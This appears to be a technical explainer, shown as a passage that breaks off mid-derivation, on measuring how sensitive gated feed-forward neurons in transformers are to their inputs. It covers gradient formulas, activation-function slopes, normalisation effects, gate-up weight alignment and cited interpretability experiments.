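# Measuring a neuron's sensitivity to its inputs in transformers with gated linear units

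## What is a gated neuron, and what does it mean to call it sensitive?

A gated neuron is a hidden unit in the feed-forward layers of most current language models. It computes two weighted sums of the same input, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. Its sensitivity is the rate at which this product changes when the input changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, use this rate to find which earlier parts of the network a neuron responds to. In older models, they could identify those parts from a single list of weights, but for a gated neuron they also need to know the input.

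### What a neuron reads and where it writes

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. The vector starts as an embedding that the model looks up for the token, and each layer then adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward layers) work on one token at a time and contain the neurons.

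Before an MLP layer reads the residual stream, the model normalises it, nowadays usually by its root mean square. For a residual-stream vector h with d entries, the version in *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) is

xᵢ = γᵢ hᵢ / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d + ε)

where γᵢ is a learned scale for entry i and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling h leaves x almost unchanged. The normalised vector x is what every neuron in the layer receives, and "input" below means x. Elhage and colleagues set normalisation aside, arguing that up to a variable scaling it merges into the neighbouring weights. That is a fair simplification for reading weights, but the scaling factor itself depends on h, so it comes back as soon as anyone takes derivatives with respect to the residual stream.

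Current designs vary in how they normalise and carry the residual stream. Gemma 4 normalises after each layer as well as before it (Gemma Team, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*). *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) widened the residual stream fourfold, and *LLM Architecture Gallery* (Raschka) lists several later models with four streams, including Tencent's Hy4. In DeepSeek's design, each layer still receives a single vector of the ordinary width, mixed from the four streams, so the form of a neuron's input is unchanged.

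An MLP layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, writes out the older, ungated kind this way, which in the notation used here is

MLP(x) = Σⱼ φ(vⱼ·x) wⱼ

Neuron j reads x by taking the dot product of x with its input weights vⱼ (multiply entry by entry, then add). It then applies an activation function φ and writes to the residual stream by adding its output weights wⱼ, scaled by the result.

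### One reading or two

GPT-2 has ordinary neurons of this kind, with a smooth activation function called GELU (*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, 2026). Such a neuron's activation depends on a single number, v·x. Moving the input at right angles to v doesn't change that number, so only movement along v can change the activation.

A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, the gate weights g and the up weights u. Its activation is

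a(x) = φ(g·x)(u·x)

and it writes a(x)w. The scalars g·x and u·x are its gate reading and up reading. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, call the up weights "linear input" weights; the object is the same.

As a running example, let g and u both have length 1, and let φ be SiLU, the function z/(1+e⁻ᶻ), which is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. Suppose the gate reading is 2 and the up reading is 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.762, so the activation is 3 × SiLU(2) ≈ 5.285. If the up reading changes to −3, the activation becomes −5.285, so the neuron subtracts 5.285w from the residual stream instead of adding it.

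Signs alone make a neuron's weights hard to interpret. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both u and w doesn't change a neuron's behaviour, so the sign of u means nothing by itself. Their later paper, *GLUScope* (2026), describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights promote the word "again" and whose gate and up weights both point roughly opposite to the output weights. On real text, 67.7% of its activations had a positive gate reading and a negative up reading, although Gerstner and Schütze had expected the two readings to share a sign most of the time because g and u are so similar. The cases that made sense to a human reader, where "again" was a plausible next word, occurred mostly when both readings were negative, as they were in about 17% of activations.

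### The variants and where they are in use

Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units in 2017, using a sigmoid as φ. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put them into the transformer's MLP and tried replacing the sigmoid with other functions. A gated layer needs three weight matrices where an ordinary one needs two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the comparison fair. After full pre-training, the ordinary ReLU model had a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.677, against 1.633 for GeGLU, 1.636 for SwiGLU, 1.645 for ReGLU and 1.648 for a bilinear layer, which has no φ. Multiplying two readings together, without a nonlinearity, therefore gave about two thirds of the best improvement. Shazeer offered no explanation for these results.

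| Variant | φ(z) | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | SiLU, z/(1+e⁻ᶻ) | Llama 3, Qwen 3, Mistral, DeepSeek-V4 |
| GeGLU | GELU, z times the normal cumulative probability of z | Gemma 2, Gemma 4 |
| ReGLU | ReLU, the larger of z and 0 | Models trained to keep most neurons at zero |
| Bilinear | z | Interpretability research |

SwiGLU is the most widely adopted variant, according to *Prox* (2026), and Raschka records that Marin's 535-billion-parameter base model of November 2026 still uses it. That model and DeepSeek-V4 divide their neurons into groups called experts and run only a few groups per token, but each neuron inside an expert still follows the formula above. The documentation of fairseq2, a modelling library, specifies GELU for Gemma 4's gated layers. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses ReLU on the gate because it produces exact zeros.

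*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes the smooth variants as a family of functions, z·sigmoid(βz), with a single parameter β. Setting β = 1 gives SiLU, β = 1.7 comes close to GELU, and β = 0 gives a linear function, which makes the layer bilinear.

Some current models have no gate. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 architecture, for example, uses ordinary neurons with a squared ReLU. *Training nGPT* (2026) adopted that design for comparability, then tried SwiGLU instead and found that the gap in training loss grew to 1% in SwiGLU's favour.

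### Gradients in two dimensions

We can draw the example neuron on paper, with g along the horizontal axis and u along the vertical axis. In a real model, g and u need not be at right angles, but making them so here simplifies the arithmetic. The part of the input that lies in the plane of the paper is then the point (2, 3).

Moving the point right by 0.01 raises the activation by about 0.0327, a rate of 3.27. Moving it up by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.0176, a rate of 1.76. The vector of these two rates, (3.27, 1.76), is the input gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Its length, √(3.27² + 1.76²) ≈ 3.72, is the rate of increase in that direction and is called the neuron's sensitivity at this input.

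In any other direction, the rate is the rate along the gradient multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the gradient. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The neuron's directional sensitivity is the rate along a chosen unit direction.

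The gradient turns as the input moves:

| Gate reading, up reading | Activation | Input gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 5.285 | (3.27, 1.76) | 3.72 |
| 2, −3 | −5.285 | (−3.27, 1.76) | 3.72 |
| 2, 0 | 0 | (0, 1.76) | 1.76 |
| 0, 3 | 0 | (1.50, 0) | 1.50 |
| −6, 3 | −0.045 | (−0.04, −0.01) | 0.04 |

When the gate reading is 2 and the up reading is 0, the neuron responds only to movement along its up weights u. When the gate reading is 0 and the up reading is 3, it responds only to movement along its gate weights g. An ordinary neuron's gradient always lies on the line through its weight vector v, although its size can change and, for SiLU or GELU, its direction can reverse where the function slopes gently downward. A gated neuron's gradient can lie along different lines in the plane spanned by g and u, so knowing those weights isn't enough to tell which line it is on.

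### Firing, sensitivity, attribution and effect

Researchers ask at least four different things about a neuron under the heading of how much it matters, and the answers can disagree completely.

The size of the neuron's activation, 5.285 in the example, is how strongly it fires. Its sensitivity is how much the activation would change if the input were a little different. The table has two inputs at which the neuron is sensitive even though its activation is 0. At one of them, with readings of 2 and 0, a step of 0.1 along u raises the activation from 0 to 0.176. A ReLU neuron without a gate cannot do this, because while v·x is below zero its output stays at zero under any small change.

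It is just as easy to produce the opposite case, in which the neuron fires strongly but does not respond to a change in its input. At the input (2, 3), a step of 0.1 along the unit direction (−0.47, 0.88) only moves the activation from 5.285 to 5.280, because the rise in the up reading and the fall in the gate reading nearly cancel. This happens even though the direction has a cosine of 0.88 with the up weights, which alone would suggest a strong response. A step of the same size along the gradient raises the activation to 5.662. In a full-sized model, most independent directions have no effect because they are at right angles to both g and u. The smaller version of DeepSeek-V4, for example, has a width of 4,096, which leaves 4,094 such directions.

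In DeepSeek-V4, a neuron can be at its maximum activation and have no sensitivity to small changes in its input. DeepSeek-AI clamped each neuron's up component to the range from −10 to 10 and capped its gate component at 10 to stop outliers from destabilising training. When both components exceed 10 before clamping, the activation is about 100 and its gradient with respect to the input is zero.

Attribution measures how much of the activation came from some earlier component. The usual estimate multiplies a derivative by the size of what the component wrote. Suppose an earlier neuron supplied two of the three units of up reading, and ignore normalisation. The estimate is 1.76 × 2 = 3.52, which is how much the activation falls when that contribution is removed. Now suppose the neuron supplied the whole gate reading instead. The estimate is 3.27 × 2 = 6.54, but removing the gate reading can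 lower the activation by no more than its full value, 5.285. Attribution also differs from sensitivity in a more basic way, because it is zero for any direction in which no earlier component has written anything, however sensitive the neuron is to that direction.

Finally, the neuron's effect on the model's output depends on w and on how later layers use it. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) measured this effect directly in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*. They gave seven models prompts with a one-word factual answer, shifted the activation of randomly chosen neurons by up to 10 in either direction, and recorded the probability of the correct word. For shifts of up to 2, this probability changed almost linearly with the shift (a correlation of at least 0.95) for 92 to 97% of neurons in six of the models and for 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. The slope of that line is the neuron empirical gradient. About half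 of the neurons had a positive slope and half a negative one.

The neuron empirical gradient measures how the output changes with the neuron's activation, while the input gradient measures how the activation changes with the neuron's input, so neither can replace the other. Zhao and colleagues also compared their measured slopes with gradients from backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a network. The sizes agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the signs often differed. With signs included, the correlation was −0.89 in BERT-base and 0.30 in Llama 2 7B. They corrected for this by multiplying each gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation, which raised the correlations to nearly 1 and 0.81. The correction is based on an observed pattern, which is strange because a derivative and a slope measured over small shifts should have the same sign.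 The finding that responses are mostly linear does not depend on the correction.

Shifting an activation by hand is one kind of intervention. Another is ablation, which removes a component to see what changes. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) ablates a gated neuron by setting w to zero. This leaves the other neurons in the same layer unchanged and removes a(x)w from the residual stream for every later layer. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had when the model ran on a different text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts more cleanly than neurons do, but Gerstner and Schütze cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did not always beat simpler baselines.

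## How is the input gradient computed, and what does the activation derivative do?

The rates of 3.27 and 1.76 in the example come from the product rule of calculus, which gives the gradient of any gated neuron at any input. Suppose the input x moves by a small step Δx. The gate reading changes by g·Δx, so φ(g·x) changes by about φ'(g·x)(g·Δx), where φ' is the slope of the activation function at that reading. The up reading changes by u·Δx. Multiplying the two new values and subtracting the old activation leaves

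Δa ≈ φ'(g·x)(u·x)(g·Δx) + φ(g·x)(u·Δx) + φ'(g·x)(g·Δx)(u·Δx)

The last term is a product of two small changes, so it shrinks much faster than the others as the step gets smaller. Without it, the change is the dot product of Δx with a single vector, the input gradient:

∇a(x) = φ'(g·x)(u·x) g + φ(g·x) u

### Two routes

The first term is the gate route and the second is the up route. The activation is the product of φ(g·x) and u·x, so a change in one factor affects the activation in proportion to the other. The gradient therefore scales the gate weights g by φ'(g·x)(u·x) and the up weights u by φ(g·x).

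In the example, φ(2) = 1.762 and φ'(2) = 1.091. With an up reading of 3, the gate route has a weight of 1.091 × 3 = 3.272 and the up route has a weight of 1.762. If both readings rise by 0.1, the gradient predicts an increase of 0.503 in the activation. The true increase is 0.515, and nearly all of the difference comes from the product term omitted from the derivation.

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the same expression for a whole layer and call its two parts the "gated path" and the "un-gated path". They wanted to compare steering, which adjusts a model's internal vectors, with fine-tuning, which adjusts its weights. A small change to the gate or up matrix passes through the same two paths, with the same coefficients, as a small change to the input. Only a change to the output weights has no equivalent input change.

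### How the slope opens and shuts the routes

For SiLU, with σ standing for the sigmoid function 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ), the slope is

SiLU'(z) = σ(z)(1 + z(1 − σ(z)))

For GELU it is Φ(z) + zN(z), where Φ is the normal cumulative probability and N the normal density. ReLU has a slope of 0 below zero and 1 above it. Each cell below gives φ and then φ':

| Gate reading | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0, 0 | 0.000, 0.000 | −0.015, −0.012 |
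| −2 | 0, 0 | −0.046, −0.085 | −0.238, −0.091 |
| −1.28 | 0, 0 | −0.128, −0.125 | −0.278, 0.000 |
| 0 | 0, undefined | 0, 0.500 | 0, 0.500 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.841, 1.083 | 0.731, 0.928 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 1.954, 1.085 | 1.762, 1.091 |
| 6 | 6, 1 | 6.000, 1.000 | 5.985, 1.012 |

When the gate's pre-activation is −6, a SiLU neuron passes almost no gradient to its input through either the gate or the linear branch. With GELU, far less gets through, and with ReLU, none does.

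As the gate reading rises from there, SiLU first decreases. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives its steepest downward slope as about −0.1, near a reading of −2.4. With an up reading of 3, a neuron there has route weights of about −0.30 for the gate and −0.20 for the up route. Moving the input along the gate weights therefore lowers the activation, whereas at positive gate readings it would raise it.

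SiLU reaches its minimum value of −0.27846 at a gate reading of −1.27846. *Swish function and a Swiss mathematician* sets the derivative to zero to prove that these two numbers differ by exactly 1. The slope is zero at this minimum, so only the up route contributes to the input gradient, with a weight of about −0.28. Raising the up reading from 3 to 3.1 therefore lowers the activation from −0.835 to −0.863. A researcher who looked only at the gate weights would wrongly predict no response, and one who looked only at the up weights would expect the wrong sign.

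When the gate reading is zero, the up route contributes nothing to the gradient because φ is zero, and the gate route is weighted by half the up reading. ReLU is an exception because it has a corner at zero and therefore no derivative there, though software usually sets the derivative to 0.

For large positive gate readings, φ' approaches 1 and φ approaches the reading itself, so the gradient approaches (u·x) g + (g·x) u, the gradient of a bilinear neuron. SiLU's slope rises above 1 first, peaking at 1.1 near a reading of 2.4, so the example neuron, at 2, is close to the peak. *Spike No More* (Takase, Kiyono and colleagues, 2023), a study of sudden jumps in training loss, uses this peak and the fact that |SiLU(z)| ≤ |z| to bound the gradient of a SwiGLU layer. For a single neuron, the same two facts mean that the gate route's weight is at most 1.1 times the size of the up reading, and the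 up route's weight is at most the size of the gate reading.

GELU's slope curve has the same overall shape as SiLU's but is narrower. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) gives z·σ(1.702z) as a fast approximation to GELU. Every function of the form z·σ(βz) has the slope SiLU'(βz), so changing β changes the slope curve's width but not its height. With β = 1.702, the flat point moves from SiLU's −1.28 to −0.75.

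Some current models change the formula itself, and then the gradient changes too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the activation function as SwiGLU. The code in LLM Compressor's *gpt oss*, part of the documentation of a model-compression library, instead uses z·σ(1.702z), adds 1 to the up reading and clamps both readings at a limit of 7. Inside the clamps, the gradient is

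∇a(x) = φ'(g·x)(u·x + 1) g + φ(g·x) u

With a gate reading of 2 and an up reading of 3, the activation becomes 7.743, and the gate and up route weights become 4.295 and 1.936. More importantly, an up reading of −1, rather than 0, now makes the gate route's weight zero. At an up reading of 0, the neuron behaves locally like an ordinary neuron that reads along g, apart from its up route.

Clamping a neuron's gate or up value blocks the input gradient only through that value. In DeepSeek-V4, when the gate value exceeds its cap of 10, the clamp's slope is zero, so no gradient passes through the gate, but the gradient through the up value is still multiplied by about 10. When the up value is outside its range, its clamp blocks the gradient through that value but not through the gate.

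### Back through the normalisation

All of this concerns x, the normalised vector. Earlier parts of the network write to the residual stream h, so tracing their influence takes one more derivative. Let r be the denominator of the normalisation formula, the stream's root-mean-square size, and let ⊙ mean entry-by-entry multiplication. Then x = γ⊙h/r, and a small change Δh in the stream changes x by

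Δx ≈ γ⊙Δh / r − x (h·Δh)/(d r²)

The first part rescales the step. The second appears because a step along the stream changes r as well, and so shrinks or enlarges every entry of x. Substituting this into the neuron's formula gives its gradient with respect to the stream:

∇ₕa = (1/r) [ γ⊙∇a − (x·∇a / d)(h/r) ]

The gradient with respect to the stream is the input gradient multiplied elementwise by the learned scales γ, with the component along the stream then removed (exactly, if the tiny constant ε is zero) and the result divided by the stream's size. Multiplying by γ can also change the gradient's direction. The neuron's weight directions in the stream are γ⊙g and γ⊙u, which can point in noticeably different directions from g and u if a few entries of γ are much larger than the rest.

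The removed component is usually small. In the example, x·∇a is 3.272 × 2 + 1.762 × 3 = 11.83, and h/r has a length of about √d, which is 64 at a width of 4,096. The formula therefore subtracts a vector of length 11.83/64 ≈ 0.18, while the gradient itself has a length of 3.72 if all the learned scales are 1. Takase and colleagues dropped this term for large models. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) found that, in randomly initialised networks, the term had a negligible effect on the number of directions that survive across layers.

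The removed component is not negligible for a vector that points along the stream. If the whole stream grows by 10%, x stays the same, so the activation does too. A calculation that ignored the removed component would predict an increase of about 1.18. The same problem affects attribution: multiplying the exact gradient by what each earlier model component wrote and summing the results gives almost exactly zero, even though the activation is 5.285. This is one reason some attribution methods hold r fixed in the backward pass.

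### Why deep neurons can look insensitive

Dividing by r matters most in deep layers, because the stream tends to grow as layers add to it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the stream grows unless layers systematically add outputs that oppose what is already in it. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth over the layers it analysed by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base.

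Suppose an earlier component writes a vector of length 0.1 in the direction to which the example neuron is most sensitive, and all the learned scales are 1. The activation rises by about 0.37 if r is 1, but by only about 0.085 if r is 4.4. The neuron's weights and readings are the same in both cases, but the written vector is a smaller fraction of what the neuron reads when r is larger. In Everett's randomly initialised networks, this dilution made deep layers behave more like separate layers, each depending less on the others' outputs.

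Trained models partly compensate for this damping. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined the learned scales in 16 pretrained models from nine families and found that the scales before the MLP also grow with depth. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of the entries followed one nearly steady upward path, while the remaining 1% or so changed the scale vector's direction. Srivastava and Kanan interpret this as the network's code for depth. The size of the stream alone therefore overstates the damping, and the quantity to compare between layers is closer to γ/r than to 1/r.

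Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that the normalisation can enlarge a gradient by at most a factor of the largest learned scale divided by r. They also measured the actual factor by comparing the length of the training-loss gradient before and after it passed back through the normalisation. In the MLP branches of their own models and of pretrained ones, larger streams tended to have smaller factors, though Qwen3-8B fitted this pattern less well than the others. They measured gradients of the loss rather than of single neurons, but both pass through the same derivative.

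The effect is extreme at the first token of a text, where many models develop a few enormous entries in the stream. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the stream's length at that position spikes by a factor of 310 in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and by a factor of 11 in layer 7 of Gemma-3-12b. A neuron there can have an ordinary activation and an ordinary gradient with respect to x, yet hardly respond to anything an earlier component adds to the stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) says that the stream's size has almost no effect in the forward direction but has real consequences in the backward direction. Averages of stream sensitivity that include the first token therefore mix very different cases.

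Gemma's extra normalisation after the MLP doesn't affect the input gradient, because it comes after the neuron's activation. It does change what the neuron contributes to the residual stream.

### Computing it for a whole layer

A researcher can compute the input gradients of all the neurons in a layer from numbers that the model produces anyway:

1. Run the model on a text and save every neuron's gate reading and up reading at each token, along with h and r.
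2. Compute φ and φ' of the gate readings. Each neuron's gate-route weight is φ' times its up reading, and its up-route weight is φ.
3. Multiply each neuron's gate weights by the first number and its up weights by the second, and add the two vectors. This is the gradient with respect to x.
4. For the gradient with respect to the stream, multiply by γ entry by entry, subtract the component along the stream and divide by r. The dot product x·∇a that this requires is the gate-route weight times the gate reading plus the up-route weight times the up reading, so it needs no further pass through the weights.

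Computing the gradients adds a modest amount of arithmetic. The largest model that Chen and colleagues trained has a width of 2,048 and 5,504 neurons in each MLP layer, so its gate and up matrices have 11.3 million entries each. Step 3 needs about 34 million multiplications and additions per token and layer, less than the roughly 45 million that the model uses to compute the readings. Storage is the bigger problem. The gradients for one token in one layer take up 45 megabytes at 32-bit precision, so it is usually better to keep only what the question requires, such as each gradient's length or its dot product with one direction. Computing the dot products for the whole layer takes only two matrix-vector multiplications.

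Automatic differentiation gives the same gradient without a formula. Its usual reverse mode computes the gradient of one number per pass, so a layer of this model needs 5,504 passes. Each pass can cover every token at once, because an MLP neuron's activation at a token depends only on that token's vector. Even so, the closed form takes thousands of times less computation if the goal is all the gradients. Forward mode computes the response of every neuron to one chosen direction in a single pass. Both modes differentiate the code as it runs, including clamps, offsets and unusual activation functions.

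The closed form is the better default for models whose code the researcher knows well, provided that they check it numerically first. To do this, they move x a small distance in a random direction, then the same distance from x in the opposite direction, and divide the difference between the two activations by the distance between the two points. For the example neuron, steps of 0.01 along g give 3.27234, and the formula gives 3.27235. One random direction tests all the neurons in the layer at once and takes two extra evaluations of the MLP. A check on the formula in step 4 should move h instead of x, so that the normalisation runs again.

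This test needs 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which consecutive numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.031 apart. A step of 0.01 along g changes the example activation by 0.033, about one gap, so the measured rate would be mostly rounding error.

The check also catches swapped gate and up projections, an easy mistake because the names of the matrices vary between architectures. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) note in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* that the "up projection" in an ungated MLP is the matrix whose output goes into the activation function, whereas in a gated MLP that matrix is the gate projection. Swapping the two in the example gives an activation of 5.715 instead of 5.285, which is easy to miss by eye, but the errors in the route weights are much larger.

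Tokens with a very small r can have huge gradients, because computing the gradient involves dividing by r. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026), which uses closed-form derivatives of the normalisation to adapt models, sets a minimum of 0.5 for r, which is sensible for keeping weight updates stable. In a measurement, however, a minimum changes the derivative on the tokens where it is largest, so it is better to flag those tokens and report them separately.

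### Do trained models use the shape of φ?

Kong and colleagues tested whether the shallow negative part of SiLU is useful only during training by flattening it afterwards in a small group of neurons. To choose the group, they collected the values entering each neuron's activation function over real text, which in a gated model are the gate readings, and measured how far the distribution of those values departed from a bell curve. They call the neurons whose distributions departed furthest Wasserstein neurons, after the distance measure. These neurons tend to give very different readings for similar inputs.

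In every MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B Base, the intervention replaced negative gate readings with zero for the top neurons on this measure, leaving positive readings and all weights unchanged. For a gated neuron, this closes both routes whenever the gate reading is negative, as a ReLU gate would.

Clamping 2% of neurons in this way doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, and clamping 5% doubled it in Qwen. Clamping randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect. To match the damage from clamping 1% of Wasserstein neurons, Kong and colleagues had to clamp roughly 50% of the neurons at the other end of the scale in Mistral, 35% in Llama and 20% in Qwen.

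Clamping the Wasserstein neurons mainly impaired grammar. It caused large drops in accuracy on two benchmarks that test whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, while neither the random control nor the control with matched perplexity did. In Llama, the added prediction error was concentrated on determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles, and clamping did the most damage in the early layers. Clamping 1% of neurons in only the first four layers raised the error rate by 20% on words such as "any" and "ever", which need a negative or similar context.

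Clamping removes both the values of φ below zero and its slope there, so the experiment can't attribute the damage to either one alone. There is some evidence that differences between negative readings matter in themselves. In Pythia 1.4B, which has ordinary GELU neurons, Kong and colleagues looked at the ten pairs of similar inputs that one Wasserstein neuron separated most. In eight of them, both readings were negative but differed in size, and a function that was flat below zero would have given both the same output. Such pairs were less common in Llama, but clamping did more damage in the layers that had more of them. A negative gate reading is therefore not enough reason to discard a SwiGLU neuron as inactive.

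Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, changed the other end of the function. They took trained SwiGLU models with 9 million and 30 million parameters and altered the gate only for readings above 0.88. One change held φ at its value there, 0.623; another made it fall smoothly towards zero; and the third set it to zero at once. The table gives the average increase in loss over three training runs, together with what each change would do to the example neuron:

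| Gate above 0.88 | Gate-route weight | Up-route weight | Added loss, 9M | Added loss, 30M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.272 | 1.762 | 0 | 0 |
| Capped | 0 | 0.623 | 0.032 | 0.122 |
| Smoothly reduced | −0.347 | 0.153 | 0.093 | 0.303 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 | 0.403 | 0.960 |

Capping did the least damage in both models, and it closes the gate route in this range but leaves the up route partly open, whereas removal closes both routes and did the most damage. The changes differ in more than their slopes, since removal also takes away more of the activation and creates a sudden jump at 0.88. Even so, the ordering is consistent with useful information still passing through the up weights when the gate has stopped responding.

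In the unmodified models, only 2.7% of gate readings in the smaller model and 5.0% in the larger were above 0.88, but these readings accounted for 49% and 55% of the total squared activation. The bilinear approximation to the gradient begins to apply for these strongly gated neurons.

Ge and colleagues also trained models from scratch with a gate called MemGLU, proportional to tanh(z)/cosh(z), which peaks at 0.88 and then falls back to zero. These models ended within about 0.1% of the SwiGLU models' loss, slightly better at 9 million parameters and slightly worse at 30 million. Networks this small seem to learn equally well with either gate shape. But at a reading of 2, the MemGLU gate has a negative slope, so a neuron's gate route has the opposite sign from that of a SwiGLU neuron with the same weights. Trained weights depend on the gate shape they were trained with, so a gradient computed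 with the wrong φ' describes a different network.

When the activation's shape is learned, it may differ between layers. In *What's actually different about GPT-OSS?*, a company blog post, Costello and Hsu (2025) made the β in z·σ(βz) trainable in each layer of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. β stayed at 1.0 in the first layer, rose to 1.4 in the second and then fell fairly smoothly to 0.4 near the end. A small Llama model showed a similar pattern. Lowering β from 1 to 0.4 moves the point where the function's slope is zero from z = −1.28 to about −3.2. A gate value of −2 therefore reverses the sign of the gate route in an ordinary SwiGLU neuron, but would not do so at β = 0.4.

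## How does the angle between gate and up weights change sensitivity?

The gate route points along g and the up route along u, so the length of their sum depends on the angle between them. In the two-dimensional drawing of the example neuron, g and u were at right angles, and Pythagoras's theorem gave the sensitivity. At any other angle, the squared length of the input gradient has a third term:

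‖∇a‖² = φ'²(u·x)²‖g‖² + φ²‖u‖² + 2φφ'(u·x)(g·u)

Here ‖ ‖ means length, and φ and φ' are evaluated at the gate reading. The first term comes from the gate route, the second from the up route, and the third, the cross term, from both. If g and u have length 1, g·u equals the gate-up alignment ρ, which is the cosine of the angle between them.

For the example neuron, with readings of 2 and 3, the gate term is 10.708, the up term is 3.103 and the cross term is 11.529ρ:

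| Alignment | Cross term | Squared length | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −5.765 | 8.047 | 2.837 |
| 0 | 0 | 13.811 | 3.716 |
| 0.5 | 5.765 | 19.576 | 4.425 |

The activation is 5.285 in every row. At an alignment of 0.5, a step of 0.1 along g raises the gate reading by 0.1 and the up reading by 0.05, so both factors of the product grow. At −0.5, the same step lowers the up reading by 0.05, which offsets part of the increase from the gate.

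The formula also saves computation. The lengths of g and u and their dot product are fixed once training ends, so a researcher can compute them once per neuron. The researcher can then calculate the sensitivity at any token from the two readings there, without building the gradient vector.

Sensitivity to the residual stream depends instead on the angle between γ⊙g and γ⊙u, where γ holds the normalisation's learned scales. This angle can be very different from the one between g and u. For example, g = (1, 1)/√2 and u = (1, −1)/√2 are at right angles, but if the scales are 3 and 1, the scaled vectors point along (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8.

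### Alignment limits which readings can occur

The table keeps the readings at 2 and 3 while the alignment changes. This isolates the cross term, but the readings and the alignment are not independent. For example, if g equals u, the two readings are always equal, so no input can give 2 and 3.

Less extreme alignments make some pairs of readings rare. If the entries of x are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, readings near 2 and 3 are about 7 times as common at an alignment of 0.5 as at 0, and about 400 times less common at −0.5. The table's sensitivity of 2.837 at −0.5 is correct, but a neuron with that alignment would almost never have those readings on random inputs.

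A fairer comparison uses readings that both neurons can have. If both readings are 2, a neuron with g and u at right angles has a sensitivity of 2.804. If g equals u, the activation is zφ(z), where z is the shared reading, and the gradient is (φ(z) + zφ'(z))g. At z = 2, the gradient's length is 3.943, which is 41% more than for the neuron with g and u at right angles. A neuron with g equal to u is an ordinary neuron with one weight vector and a steeper activation function. Its gradient always lies on the line through g, and its sensitivity is zero when the reading is zero.

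### Why the sign of the alignment means nothing alone

The effect of negative alignment on a neuron's sensitivity depends on the sign of the up reading, so the table doesn't show that negative alignment always makes a neuron less sensitive. Flipping the signs of both u and w reverses the sign of the alignment but doesn't change what the neuron writes, because its activation changes sign too.

The cross term doesn't change, because the flip reverses both the up reading and g·u. In the example, an alignment of 0.5 with an up reading of 3 becomes an alignment of −0.5 with an up reading of −3, and the sensitivity is 4.425 either way.

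The sign of the whole cross term at a particular input shows whether the two routes reinforce or oppose each other. When the gate reading is positive, they reinforce each other if the up reading has the same sign as the alignment. For SiLU, this rule reverses at gate readings between −1.28 and 0, where φ is negative but its slope is positive. Below −1.28, φ and its slope are both negative, so the original rule applies again.

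### The average over random inputs

The readings depend on the alignment, so we average over inputs. Suppose again that the entries of x are independent standard normals and that g and u have length 1. The gate reading p and the up reading q are then standard normal too, with correlation ρ, so p² and q² each average 1 and pq averages ρ.

A bilinear neuron has φ(p) = p and φ' = 1, which makes the squared length of its gradient p² + q² + 2ρpq. The average of this is

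1 + 1 + 2ρ·ρ = 2 + 2ρ²

For a neuron with a ReLU gate, the squared length is p² + q² + 2ρpq when p is positive, as in the bilinear case, and zero when p is negative. Replacing x with −x flips the signs of p and q but leaves this expression unchanged, so inputs with positive p contribute exactly half of the bilinear average. The ReLU average is therefore 1 + ρ².

Full alignment doubles the expected squared length in both cases, which raises the root-mean-square sensitivity by 41%. An alignment of 0.5 raises it by 12%, and an alignment of 0.1 raises it by 0.5%. The result depends only on the square of the alignment, as the sign symmetry requires.

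Real inputs are not standard normal. Normalisation gives x a nearly fixed length (if the learned scales are equal), but this alone hardly matters. The bilinear average is the same for any distribution that favours no direction and has the same mean squared length. The trouble is that real inputs do favour some directions. Let M be the matrix of average products of the input's entries, so that M is the identity matrix in the Gaussian case. The bilinear average then becomes

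g·Mg + u·Mu + 2ρ(g·Mu)

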